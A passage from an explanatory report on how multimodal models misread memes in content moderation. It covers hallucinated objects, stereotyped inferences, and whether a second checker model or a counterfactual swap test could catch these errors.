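
The caption test recognizes only 80 kinds of object, including umbrellas but not guns, and it can't detect stereotyped inferences. In principle, contrastive decoding could weaken an association between turbans and violence if that association came from the language prior. But the model also needs what it has learned from text to recognize an allusion to Caesar or explain why a Holocaust joke is hateful. Weakening everything the model would write without a clear picture might therefore remove useful knowledge along with the stereotype.

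### Asking a second model to check

Another approach is to have a second model check each claim after the first model finishes its interpretation. Bendre and colleagues mention one such system, Woodpecker (2024), which corrects a model's output without retraining it. The meme studies described here give only indirect evidence of how well such checks would work in content moderation.

MemeTrace comes fairly close because it repeatedly checks whether its evidence is consistent. But its checks mainly concern sources, and GPT-4o both judges the evidence and writes the report. If GPT-4o mistakes an umbrella for a rifle, it may repeat the mistake when it checks.

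Two models judged explanations for MemeBench, and their combined verdicts came close to human ones. However, they had a checklist based on a human-written explanation, which made the task much easier than checking an interpretation of a new meme without one.

For visible objects, a checker could ask plain questions such as "Is there a rifle in this picture?" A checker as accurate as the small models that Khayatan and colleagues tested would miss about 30% of the invented objects that suited the scene and reject 4.5% of the real ones. If an interpretation correctly mentioned eight objects and the errors were independent, the chance of rejecting at least one would be

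1 − 0.955⁸ ≈ 0.31

Stronger models should do better, but a platform would still have to decide what to do when the two models disagree. Showing the meme to a person without either model's interpretation would be safer than automatically deleting the disputed sentence, which might be true.

Correcting the object doesn't automatically correct the conclusion drawn from it. If the checker removes the rifle from the bus stop interpretation, the accusation about men in turbans may remain, now without any stated reason. The checker would also have to check what visible or written evidence supports each conclusion and reconsider any conclusion that depended on a rejected object.

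Some stereotyped inferences occur even when the model identifies every object correctly. In the invented office meme from the section on stereotypes, a model assumes that the white man is the boss and the Black woman is his employee. Grounding would locate both people correctly, and there would be no factual error for a web search to correct. A checker could catch the error by checking whether anything in the meme shows who the boss is, but it might make the same assumption. All four models that Chen and colleagues tested tended to assume that men earned more, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that an inference is fair.

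A better check for this case would be to swap the two people's places and clothes in the photograph, then ask the model for a new interpretation. If it still calls the white man the boss, it is probably relying on his race or gender.
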